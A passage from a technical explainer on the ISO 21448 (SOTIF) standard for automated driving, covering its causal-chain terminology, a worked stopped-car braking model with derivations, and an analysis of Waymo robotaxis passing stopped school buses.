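# Model-based safety analysis of automated driving systems that mix conventional and AI-based components under the SOTIF standard

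## Driving automation, its two kinds of component, and the SOTIF standard

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that does part or all of the driving of a road vehicle. The industry sorts these systems into levels. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both. At both levels, a human driver watches the road. A level 3 system also monitors the road, so a person only has to be ready to take over. A level 4 system doesn't need a person to be ready to take over within a limited set of conditions, and a level 5 system wouldn't need one anywhere. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, including roads, speeds, weather and time of day.

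Safety engineers have long dealt with faults in car electronics, such as a failed sensor, a chip that computes the wrong number or a programming mistake. A system that has to perceive its surroundings can also misjudge a scene and drive into something when nothing in it is faulty. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), for such cases. Model-based safety analysis is one way to do the work the standard requires. Engineers model the vehicle, the road and the software, and use the models to calculate which component errors would cause a crash and how rare those errors must be. How much they can calculate depends on the kind of component.

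### One stopped car, from sensor to brakes

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) works through a small example. A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead in its lane. The moving car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short of the stationary one.

A sensor first captures the stopped car. It is either a camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and in the example it outputs ten frames a second. The contents of each frame depend on the car's colour and shape, the scenery, fog, and random noise in the hardware. The sensor is a physical device, so the division into conventional and AI-based software does not apply to it.

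Each frame goes to an AI-based object detector. The detector is a deep neural network, a function with a very large number of parameters whose values come from training on example data. In the model, it outputs the distance to the stopped car, or the maximum range if it finds nothing. Finding nothing when the car is within range is called a missed detection. Nobody wrote a rule for what a car looks like. Engineers generally cannot specify exactly what the network should output for every possible image, and they cannot inspect its logic the way a programmer inspects code. Instead, they run the sensor and the detector together on recorded drives and count the errors under different conditions to estimate the probability of an error.

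The detections then pass to a tracker, a conventional component that links them over time. Its central rule, "keep alive", retains an object through short gaps and drops it only after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection. A real tracker also smooths the distance estimates, usually with a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for combining noisy measurements), but Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave this out of their model. An engineer can say what the keep-alive rule should produce for any sequence of detections, and can compare the code with the rule line by line.

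The planner comes next and is also conventional here. It computes the deceleration needed to stop the car at the right spot, which is the speed squared divided by twice the distance left. At 15 m/s, the result is 1 m/s² with 112.5 metres left and 2 m/s² with half that distance. The planner does not brake while the result is below 1 m/s², and it commands full braking from 8 m/s² upward. A controller, which is also conventional software in a typical system, turns the command into brake pressure. For simplicity, Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the planner, controller and actuators as a single block called the driving policy.

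If the detector misses the stopped car for long enough, the tracker drops it and the planner's input shows an empty road, so the planner keeps driving. The tracker and planner are conventional components that meet their specifications, yet they pass the AI-based detector's error on to the brakes. Because their rules are explicit, an engineer can also trace a failure to brake back to the detector outputs that would cause it. This backward reasoning stops at the detector because no one can list the images that make the network fail, so engineers have to measure its failures instead.

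Odometry, which gives the planner the car's own speed, blurs the division between conventional and AI-based components a little. It combines a wheel sensor with an estimation algorithm. The algorithm is ordinary software, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima model its output with probabilities, as they do the detector's, because the measurement is noisy. Statistics are therefore needed wherever the system measures something. The neural network differs in that its errors follow no rule an engineer can write down, and a slight change in its input can change its output a great deal.

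Definitions of AI disagree on where the border between conventional and AI-based components lies. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) compare several in *What's Really Different with AI?*. They find the one in the EU's AI Act so broad that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could count as AI. They adopt the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, under which an AI model draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This covers some traditional expert systems as well as everything that learns from data. Trained neural networks are the AI models that matter in driving.

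Nolte and colleagues, who work at TU Braunschweig and in German industry, also think that engineers blame AI for too much. Much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and this is as much a problem for a hand-written planner as for a neural network. It also limits what checking a conventional component can achieve. Comparing the planner's code with its rule can show whether the code follows the rule, but not whether the rule suits every road the car will meet. The two main safety standards for car electronics roughly split these two questions between them.

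### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, that is, departs from its specified behaviour. For example, an electronic fault might fire an airbag while the car is cruising. In the stopped-car example, a programming error that made the tracker drop an object sooner than the specification allows would also be a malfunction. The scope of the draft revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, meaning how well they do their job when they work as specified.

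ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies, which are either inadequacies in the specification or limits in a technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. The formal definitions are partly circular, since an insufficiency counts as one only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. This can happen without any fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the system's perception is not accurate enough for that sign in those circumstances. The standard calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness a triggering condition.

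ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 could overlap, since ISO grants that a functional insufficiency might be regarded as a systematic fault. It separates the two concepts mainly because their remedies differ. Under ISO 26262, developers assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, while under ISO 21448 they have to question the intended function itself. The distinction matters for neural networks because a detector that misses a car in fog may contain no bug to fix. Czarnecki and Kuwajima judge that ISO 26262 does not cover such insufficiencies well enough. ISO 21448 includes insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope.

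The SOTIF standard applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings and that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. This includes emergency braking and all driving automation from level 1 to level 5. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a level 2 system is steering. It excludes cyberattacks, eye damage from a lidar beam, deliberate abuse, and functions that have long-established safety methods, such as airbags and stability control.

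### Why a component without an integrity requirement still matters

SOTIF analyses rate hazards on three scales borrowed from ISO 26262. Severity is how badly people would be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the misbehaviour would be dangerous, with E4 the highest class. Controllability is how well the driver or other people involved could avert the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

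Under ISO 26262, the three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with higher levels requiring stricter development. Many mild or rare combinations fall below A and receive the label QM, for quality management. This label means that no special integrity requirement applies, but a QM component can still cause harm.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue against that conclusion with a case from hands-off driving, a feature that lets the driver of a level 2 car release the steering wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road close to a real motorway, and the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its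 lane and hits another vehicle. The team, from the chip maker Qualcomm, rates this S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. Part of the team's reasoning is that the driver remains responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed, though a driver may well not know exactly where that is.

SOTIF filters hazardous behaviours differently. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a developer may set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each hazard it can cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Neither criterion depends on exposure. The hands-off case meets neither, so it stays in the analysis.

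In the ISO 26262 rating table, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard rated S2 and C2 gets QM when exposure is low, level A when it is medium and level B when it is high. Low exposure alone can therefore remove the integrity requirement, whereas the SOTIF filter does not exclude a hazard because its exposure is low. A hazard rated S1 and C1 gets QM at every exposure and still passes into the SOTIF analysis. The Qualcomm team assumes, without calculating it, that the hands-off feature's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, but the argument about the filter does not depend on that assumption.

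### The activities, clause by clause

The working part of ISO 21448 is clauses 5 to 13. Clause 5 covers specification and design, in which the developer writes down the operational design domain, the use cases, the driving policy and the system architecture. The specification can already be insufficient at this stage, before anyone has trained a network, for example if the specified detection range is too short for the speeds in the domain.

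Under clause 6, the developer looks for hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, whatever its cause. Examples include failing to brake for a stopped car and braking hard for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues trace how the standard treats unneeded braking for emergency braking systems. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision or make passengers fall. A rear-end collision is harmful and not always controllable, so the behaviour needs further analysis. The search extends beyond the operational design domain. Under the same clause, the developer also sets acceptance criteria, the levels below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable.

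Under Clause 7, the developer searches for possible insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. The search covers the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and the ways people might misuse the system. For the stopped car, a low detection rate would be the insufficiency, and fog or an unusual-looking vehicle might be part of the trigger. The developer also has to estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, compare the risk with the acceptance criteria, and decide whether the function can be safe enough as it stands.

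If it cannot, the developer makes a change under clause 8, such as using a better sensor, restricting the function (no operation in fog, for example), handing control back to the driver, or making misuse harder. The developer then adds the changes to the specification and restarts the process from clause 5.

If the function needs no changes, the developer draws up a verification and validation strategy under clause 9. This involves choosing and justifying test methods and turning the acceptance criteria into testable targets, such as a distance driven without a hazardous event.

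ISO 21448 sorts all the scenarios a vehicle might meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, so it covers testing in two clauses.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately, then test the integrated system, and evaluate the remaining risk from the known hazardous scenarios of area 2. For example, if they have found that the detector performs poorly on cars stopped in fog, they can stage or simulate that situation as often as they like.

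This is not possible in area 3, because nobody can write a test for a situation that no one has thought of. Clause 11 requires the developer to search for such situations, typically by driving in real traffic and running long fleet tests, and then to show that the risk from those still undiscovered meets the acceptance criteria. The evidence for this can only be statistical, because nobody has seen the remaining situations.

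Discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a remedy moves it to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates discovery for navigation software. AI agents compose scene layouts with features such as occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage, and a simulator runs the software in them. A layout in which the software violates a safety boundary gets the label "area 3", and engineers then reclassify it as area 2 and work on a remedy. Strictly, a scenario leaves area 3 as soon as someone finds it, but the label is still useful because a steady flow of such finds suggests that area 3 remains large.

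After testing, reviewers examine the results of all the earlier activities under clause 12. The developer must argue that the system has achieved SOTIF, and this argument is the basis for recommending whether to release the system. Under clause 13, the manufacturer monitors vehicles in the field, checks whether the risk estimate made at release still holds, and feeds new problems back into the process.

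### Status of the standard

ISO published the first edition of the SOTIF standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019. ISO widened the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify the hazard model, and added a clause on operation.

Developers currently work with the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, but a second edition is under way. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025 and assigns it to the ISO working group on functional safety. The latest step recorded in ISO's own project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the study of a working draft, an early stage that began on 3 July 2026. Its scope text is still identical to the one from 2022. The revision of ISO 26262 is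 further along. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of that standard's Part 8 on 14 October 2026.

### The analysis without a method

Clause 7 is the least developed part of the 2022 edition. Developers are supposed to analyse the system architecture for potential insufficiencies, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the standard gives no concrete method for doing so. They also find little detailed guidance on evaluating the severity of a hazard, and no adequate way to specify errors that become dangerous only through repetition. A single missed detection of the stopped car is usually harmless, because the automated car can brake a little harder afterwards, but the same error repeated over many frames can cause a collision. An average error rate does not distinguish scattered misses from an unbroken run of them.

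ISO 21448 does give developers some places to start. It has an annex with guidance on scenario and system analyses, and its bibliography includes the handbook for STPA, an established technique for finding unsafe control actions in complex systems. But developers still lack a prescribed method for calculating the probability that the vehicle crashes from a measured property of one component, such as how often the detector misses a car.

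According to Nolte and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles, also leaves open how to connect the analysis of a system with the performance figures of a neural network, and it assumes that someone has already done that analysis and derived requirements from it. Model-based methods try to calculate this connection. They use the conventional components, whose rules engineers can write down, to work out what the AI-based ones must achieve.

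## From functional insufficiency to harm: the standard's causal chain

ISO has a separate term for each of the several steps between a detector being weak in fog and a person being injured. The terms are easy to confuse, partly because everyday English uses "hazard" for nearly all of them. The car travelling towards a stationary car in its lane can illustrate the whole chain.

### The links in the stopped-car example

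The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness that exists before the drive starts. It can belong to the whole vehicle or to one element, such as a hardware or software component. If the developer specifies braking that is too gentle for a stopped car, the specification is insufficient at vehicle level, and the car will stop too late even if every component works as it should. At element level, specifying too short a detection range is also an insufficiency of specification, while a low detection rate is a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give all three examples. The standard's 2022 text is inconsistent about whether the vehicle as a whole can have a performance insufficiency. The scope statement lists performance insufficiencies only for elements, while a note to the definition allows them at both levels.

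ISO calls a suspected weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency, and drops the adjective once someone has established that the weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse.

A triggering condition is part of the scenario, not the system. If a detector misses a stopped car in fog, the triggering condition includes both the car and the fog, because there would be no missed detection without the car. The detector has the same weakness on every drive, but the triggering condition is present only some of the time. Several conditions can build up gradually.

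When a trigger activates a weakness in an element, the element produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Here the detector reports an empty road. The vehicle may still behave safely, because the tracker can bridge a short gap. ISO calls a weakness a single-point insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour directly, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only together with a weakness in another element. If the vehicle also had a radar that could start the braking on its own, a miss by the camera's detector would lead to hazardous behaviour only if the radar missed the other car too.

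Hazardous behaviour is always behaviour of the whole vehicle. In the example, the car does not brake when it should. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, which here is that the car may run into something. A hazardous event also requires a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm, such as approaching a stationary car that is close enough to hit. Similarly, braking hard for no reason is hazardous behaviour even on an empty motorway, but there is a hazardous event only if another vehicle is following.

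Harm is the last link in the causal chain. ISO 21448 takes the term from ISO 26262, where it covers only injury and damage to people's health, so damage to a vehicle alone does not count. A hazardous event does not always lead to harm, because people may still be able to control it. For example, the driver of a level 2 car can brake, or the driver of the stationary car can pull away.

Misuse enters the chain at two places. Direct misuse helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, and ISO treats it as a possible triggering condition. An example is a driver activating a motorway function in a city, where it does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep in a level 2 car, only makes the outcome harder to control or more severe. In ISO's example of a level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver, harm occurs only if one condition triggers a wrong path, the driver is inattentive,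 and another condition makes the camera overlook the inattention. The accident therefore involves two functional insufficiencies, each with its own trigger.

### A circle in the definitions

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to use these terms for calculation in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) and found that the definitions are circular. A hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The diagrams in ISO 21448 suggest that it means behaviour that a triggered insufficiency causes and that can lead to a hazard. But the definitions of insufficiency, triggering condition and hazard all use the term "hazardous behaviour" themselves. The definition of SOTIF depends on the same terms, and Putze and colleagues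 conclude that the standard does not clearly define even its own objective.

Another group, working on how to identify triggering conditions, had already noticed this and replaced some of the definitions with its own.

The repair starts at the other end of the chain, with harm, whose existing definition does not depend on any of the disputed terms. Putze and colleagues then define a hazard as a potential source of harm, the wording of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. This removes the reference to what caused the hazard. They define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. The existing definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency then work unchanged. In the stopped-car example, an analyst would begin with the injured people, ask what could injure them (closing on a stationary car too fast to stop),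 then ask which behaviour creates that danger (not braking), and finally look for the weakness in the detector and the conditions that expose it.

The term "hazardous event" also needs a clearer definition. ISO 21448 defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, while ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a combination of a hazard and an operational situation, which can last for a while. Under the second definition, the whole approach to the stopped car might count as one hazardous event. Putze and colleagues restrict the term to a point in time, which at least makes it clear what to count. They also change two of the rating scales. The inherited definition of exposure refers to a "failure mode", although SOTIF deals with systems in which nothing has failed. Controllability covers only people's reactions, but a driverless car may have to avoid harm without human help, for example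 by emergency braking, so they include the system's reactions as well.

These changes make the vocabulary consistent but not precise. Under the repaired definition, behaviour is hazardous if it can lead to a potential source of harm, and almost anything a moving car does could qualify, even stopping four metres short of the stationary car instead of the intended five. A note to ISO's definition of acceptance criterion allows physical parameters that set the threshold for hazardous behaviour, but someone still has to work out the values.

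Another limit, according to Putze and colleagues, is that the standard equates the intended functionality with the specified one, although what society demands, what the engineers had in mind and what they wrote down can all differ. They also question the standard's definition of harm, which excludes damage to property and the environment, while Guide 51's definition includes it.

### Ice plates on a truck

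Putze and colleagues use an example with a branching causal chain, unlike the single chain in the stopped-car example. An automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof, and the car's design has two weaknesses. Its sensors have a limited ability to observe the load of a vehicle ahead, which is a performance insufficiency. Its planner's manoeuvre for dodging a falling load is also inadequate, which is an insufficiency of specification.

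The ice on the truck activates the sensing weakness. Because the car does not detect the ice, it does not increase its distance from the truck, which is the hazardous behaviour. The hazard is the unadjusted distance. The hazardous event occurs when the ice begins to fall. Plates of ice may then hit the car and injure the people inside.

The falling ice also triggers the planner's weakness. The car swerves to avoid the plates, which would prevent the injury if done well, but a bad manoeuvre creates new hazards. The car may endanger a vehicle in the next lane, or it may skid and endanger its own occupants, who could be hurt if it rolls over or collides with oncoming traffic. A basic collision-avoidance function may also cut the manoeuvre short to protect the vehicle in the next lane, causing the car to hit the ice after all.

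The ice plates can therefore cause injury in two ways, through the missing distance or through the interrupted swerve. Any calculation of the probability of that injury has to include both. Fixing the sensors would not correct the planner's weakness.

The example also shows that analysts must choose where in the chain to put the hazard. Some of ISO's examples treat the collision as the hazard, which suits an engineer studying seat belts and airbags. Putze and colleagues prefer a hazard that arises earlier, because emergency braking and other countermeasures can still help until impact. Czarnecki and Kuwajima stay closer to the standard and list rear-ending another vehicle as a hazard. Both conventions describe the same accident with the stopped car, but teams using different ones will produce hazard lists that do not match line by line.

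### Sorting the conditions of a scenario

In that example, falling ice both makes the short distance dangerous and triggers the swerve. The stationary car is both the object that the detector misses and the object that the automated car hits. Other conditions have only one of these two roles. STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model of Czarnecki and Kuwajima, extends the standard's chain with a way to sort conditions by role. An engineer asks two questions about each condition: does it affect whether the hazardous behaviour leads to harm, and does it affect the system's input, which includes sensor data, stored maps and messages from other vehicles or from the roadside?

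For a car that fails to brake and has a camera as its sensor, the answers look like this:

| | Affects the input | Does not affect the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects whether the behaviour causes harm** | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| **Does not affect whether it causes harm** | The obstacle's colour | The stationary car's mileage |

The obstacle appears in the image, and without it the failure to brake would be harmless. Its colour changes the image but not the severity of a collision. Friction affects how quickly the moving car can stop once it brakes, but the camera does not measure it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give these three examples but none for the remaining group, which an analyst can ignore. The mileage example is only an illustration added here.

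Engineers can see from the grouping how much of the world they have to model at each stage. Under clause 6, they assess how bad a failure to brake would be, whatever caused it. They need the intended driving policy and the conditions in the top row, such as the obstacle and the friction, but not a model of the camera image, so they can leave out colour for now. Under clause 7, they look for the causes inside the system and assess how likely these are. They keep the top-row conditions in the model and add those that affect only the input, such as colour.

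How a condition is classified depends on the system. Paint colour would make little difference to a car that relied on radar alone, and friction would become an input if the car estimated it from wheel slip. A single condition can also have several effects. Ice on the road lowers friction and changes the camera image, so an engineer has to separate these effects before classifying them.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a triggering condition must affect the input, although many conditions that affect the input trigger nothing. A car's colour, for example, affects the input but may or may not have caused a particular missed detection. The requirement that a trigger affect the input suits detectors better than brakes, because a slippery road can expose weak braking without changing the sensor data. ISO counts limited actuation among the performance insufficiencies, and under the standard's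 broader definition the slippery road would arguably be a triggering condition.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Many of the incidents took place in Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and stay stopped. The cars' behaviour was plainly wrong, but it is less clear where in the causal chain it went wrong, because in several of the documented cases the car had already stopped or slowed down for the bus.

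The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo robotaxi came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. The news report *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* recorded Waymo's first explanation, that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car. On that account, the bus's position was the triggering condition and the limited view was a performance insufficiency in sensing.

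The recall that followed in December has a different explanation. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and describes software that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove on to clear the way. The priority-vehicle features existed before the release but had not produced this behaviour.

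In these cases the software had registered the bus, so a missed object does not explain them. Two possible weaknesses remain. The new method may have predicted the situation badly, which would be a performance insufficiency in the prediction component, or the rules may have ranked "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for a school bus", which would be an insufficiency of specification. The remedy changed the ranking, which is the best evidence for a weak specification but not proof, because developers can break a causal chain at whichever link is easiest to change. The old prediction method had not led to the behaviour under the same features, so the two weaknesses may have been dangerous only in combination, as in ISO's multiple-point case.

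The case may fall outside SOTIF. If Waymo's specification already required the car to stay put and the code did something else, the error was an ordinary software fault, which ISO 26262 covers. In the report, Waymo does not reproduce the specification, leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, and does not state whether the prediction method used a neural network. Waymo presumably did not want a car to pass a school bus, but under the standard the intended functionality is the specified one, and outsiders cannot read the specification.

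The incidents also don't all fit the recall's explanation. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 passes from 19 August to 14 November. At least seven of these are therefore not among Waymo's 12, either because they had another cause or because Waymo did not count them as citations. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine passes since May 2025. That count starts before the August release, but without the individual dates it is unclear whether any of the passes happened before the release.

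Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, one of its cars stopped in Austin for a bus that was showing red lights and had both stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

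This path differs from the one in the recall. A wrong answer from a person was enough to release the car, without the software needing to compute that it was blocking anyone. Remote assistance falls within the scope of ISO 21448 when it can lead to hazards, so the standard applies here too. The software apparently could not determine on its own whether the signals were active, which suggests a limit in perception. A rule that lets one mistaken answer release the car may also be a weakness in the specification. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo said in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". This also suggests that reading the lights was part of the problem, though a company might gather such data as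 a precaution.

Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour in the recall, so none of those incidents reached harm, the last link of the chain. Some did become hazardous events. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo argues that the risk was limited because the sensors and software that detect people and avoid collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. This argument relies on control by the system itself, which the inherited definition of controllability leaves out and which Putze and colleagues would add.

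STEAM's two questions are enough to classify most of the conditions in these incidents. A child on the road, for example, affects both the harm and the sensor input. The stop arm is harder to classify. It appears in the camera image and does not injure anyone, but it changes what the car is supposed to do, which neither question covers. A stationary car in the lane does not raise this problem, because the object that requires braking is also the one the car would hit.

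On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is not public, and reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. Without the total, an incident rate cannot be calculated from that majority. The regulator had also collected cases for almost a year after the remedy, while the faulty release had been in broad use for only about two months before it. The later incidents do show that the remedy did not end the hazardous behaviour. They may have come from the old weakness or from others, such as the handling of remote answers, and NHTSA opened the query partly to find out which.

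## Hazardous behaviour patterns: which deviations of the vehicle cause a crash

Lists of hazardous behaviours typically include "failing to brake for a stopped car", but this entry covers lapses with very different results. In the running example, a car approaches a stationary one at 15 m/s and should begin braking 112.5 metres before its intended stopping point. If it begins two seconds late, it can still stop there by braking at about 1.4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² over the remaining 82.5 metres. If it begins on time and slows to 2.5 m/s, but then releases the brakes for two seconds and speeds up, starting 8 metres from the stationary car, even full braking afterwards does not prevent a collision.

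Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe dangerous behaviour with hazardous behaviour patterns, which specify how large a deviation from the intended driving must be, how long it must last and when it must occur to be hazardous in a given scenario. The patterns give developers the numerical threshold that ISO's definition of hazardous behaviour does not specify. Because they describe only the vehicle's motion, whatever its cause, a developer who replaces the object detector can keep the same patterns.

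### Candidate deviations from guide words

To find the deviations worth analysing, engineers can use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a technique that applies a short list of guide words to each intended action. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply "no", "less" and "more" to two intended behaviours of an automated speed control:

| Intended behaviour | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
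| Braking for a stationary vehicle | No braking | Braking interruption | The car hits the stationary vehicle |
| | Less braking | Insufficient braking | The car hits the stationary vehicle |
| | More braking | Unintended hard braking | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Following a vehicle at a safe distance | No braking | Braking interruption | The car hits the vehicle in front when that vehicle brakes |
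| | More acceleration | Unintended acceleration | The car hits the vehicle in front when that vehicle brakes |
| | More braking | Unintended hard braking | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |

The deviations in the table are only candidates. Braking slightly too gently, for example, counts as "less braking" but is usually harmless. Engineers also have to consider the speeds, slopes, curves and levels of road friction in the operational design domain, because each can change how much deviation the car can tolerate. They need a model in which they can test the deviations to separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

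### A model of the approach

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), which Czarnecki and Kuwajima built on STEAM, uses a high-level scenario model to find which deviations cause a crash. The model combines the driving policy with the car's motion, in which acceleration changes the speed and speed changes the position. It leaves out perception, so the policy always receives the true speed and distance.

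The analysis begins with the intended behaviour, without any deviation. The car stops at the intended point after 15 seconds, so the policy is safe in this scenario. A collision here would have revealed an insufficiency of specification.

Next, the engineers add a switch between the policy and the car. In any chosen 0.1-second time step, the switch can replace the braking command with an acceleration of 1 m/s², or with zero acceleration if the car is already at its top speed of 15 m/s. This represents a planner whose input shows a clear road and which would therefore return to cruising speed. When the interruption ends, the policy takes over again and brakes as hard as the remaining distance requires, up to 8 m/s². The model records whether the distance to the stationary car reaches zero and, if so, the impact speed.

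The policy's commands change abruptly, which would make a real car jerk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this because a smoother policy would still need about the same braking on average. They later compared the model with real driving software in a simulator.

### The shortest interruption that causes a collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that the shortest dangerous interruption has an exact formula but omit the derivation, which takes only a few lines of school mechanics.

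Suppose the car has slowed to speed v when an interruption of τ seconds begins. Up to then it has been braking at 1 m/s² towards a point 5 metres short of the stationary car, so the distance between the cars is v²/2 + 5. During the interruption it travels vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches speed v + τ. From that speed, full braking at 8 m/s² takes (v + τ)²/16 metres. The cars do not touch if that distance fits into what is left:

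(v + τ)²/16 ≤ v²/2 + 5 − vτ − τ²/2

The spare distance, the right side minus the left side, simplifies to 7v²/16 − 9vτ/8 + 5 − 9τ²/16. For an interruption of length τ, it is smallest when v = 9τ/7, where it equals 5 − 9τ²/7. This minimum is negative only when τ exceeds √(35/9), or about 1.97 seconds, so a single shorter interruption cannot cause a collision, whenever it starts.

The worst time for an interruption is late in the braking. The critical interruption starts when the car is moving at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), with 8.2 metres between the cars. When it ends, the car has sped up to 4.5 m/s and has 1.3 metres left, exactly its stopping distance under full braking. An interruption at the start of the braking can last much longer. The car then stays at 15 m/s and needs 14.1 metres for an emergency stop, so it can go without braking for about 6.9 seconds.

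The shortest interruption does not depend on the initial speed of 15 m/s. A car that approached faster would also slow to 2.5 m/s at the same distance, so its limit would still be 1.97 seconds. The standstill gap and the assumed acceleration both have a large effect. Reducing the gap from 5 to 2.5 metres lowers the limit to 1.39 seconds. If the car only held its speed during the interruption, the limit would rise to 2.96 seconds. Road friction has a smaller effect. Cutting the maximum braking from 8 to 4 m/s² lowers the limit only to 1.73 seconds, because at such low speeds the car covers most of the distance during the interruption and little while braking.

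Assuming acceleration makes the result more cautious, but the basic model also leaves out reaction time, which makes it less cautious. A real system needs time to detect the object again and build up brake pressure, and the interruption in effect continues during that time. If this took 0.3 seconds, the fault itself could last only 1.67 seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a full analysis has to include these delays, and they added them when they compared the model with real software.

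### From interruption length to injury

An interruption that just reaches 1.97 seconds leads to contact at walking pace or less, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. To relate longer interruptions to injuries, an engineer needs to know the shortest interruption that can produce a given impact speed u.

From about 2.3 seconds upward, the worst interruption lasts right up to the impact, so the car never brakes again. It accelerates from v to u over the whole distance of v²/2 + 5 metres. The usual relation between speed, acceleration and distance gives u² − v² = v² + 10, so the starting speed is v = √(u²/2 − 5). Because the car gains 1 m/s every second, the length of the interruption is the difference between the two speeds:

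τ = u − √(u²/2 − 5)

Czarnecki and Kuwajima list the interruption lengths for the four severity classes. The last column below shows the upper limit of each range according to the formula.

| Severity | Impact speed (m/s) | Interruption in the preprint (s) | Recalculated upper limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, no injuries | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 | 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 | 2.76 |
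| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 | 3.37 |
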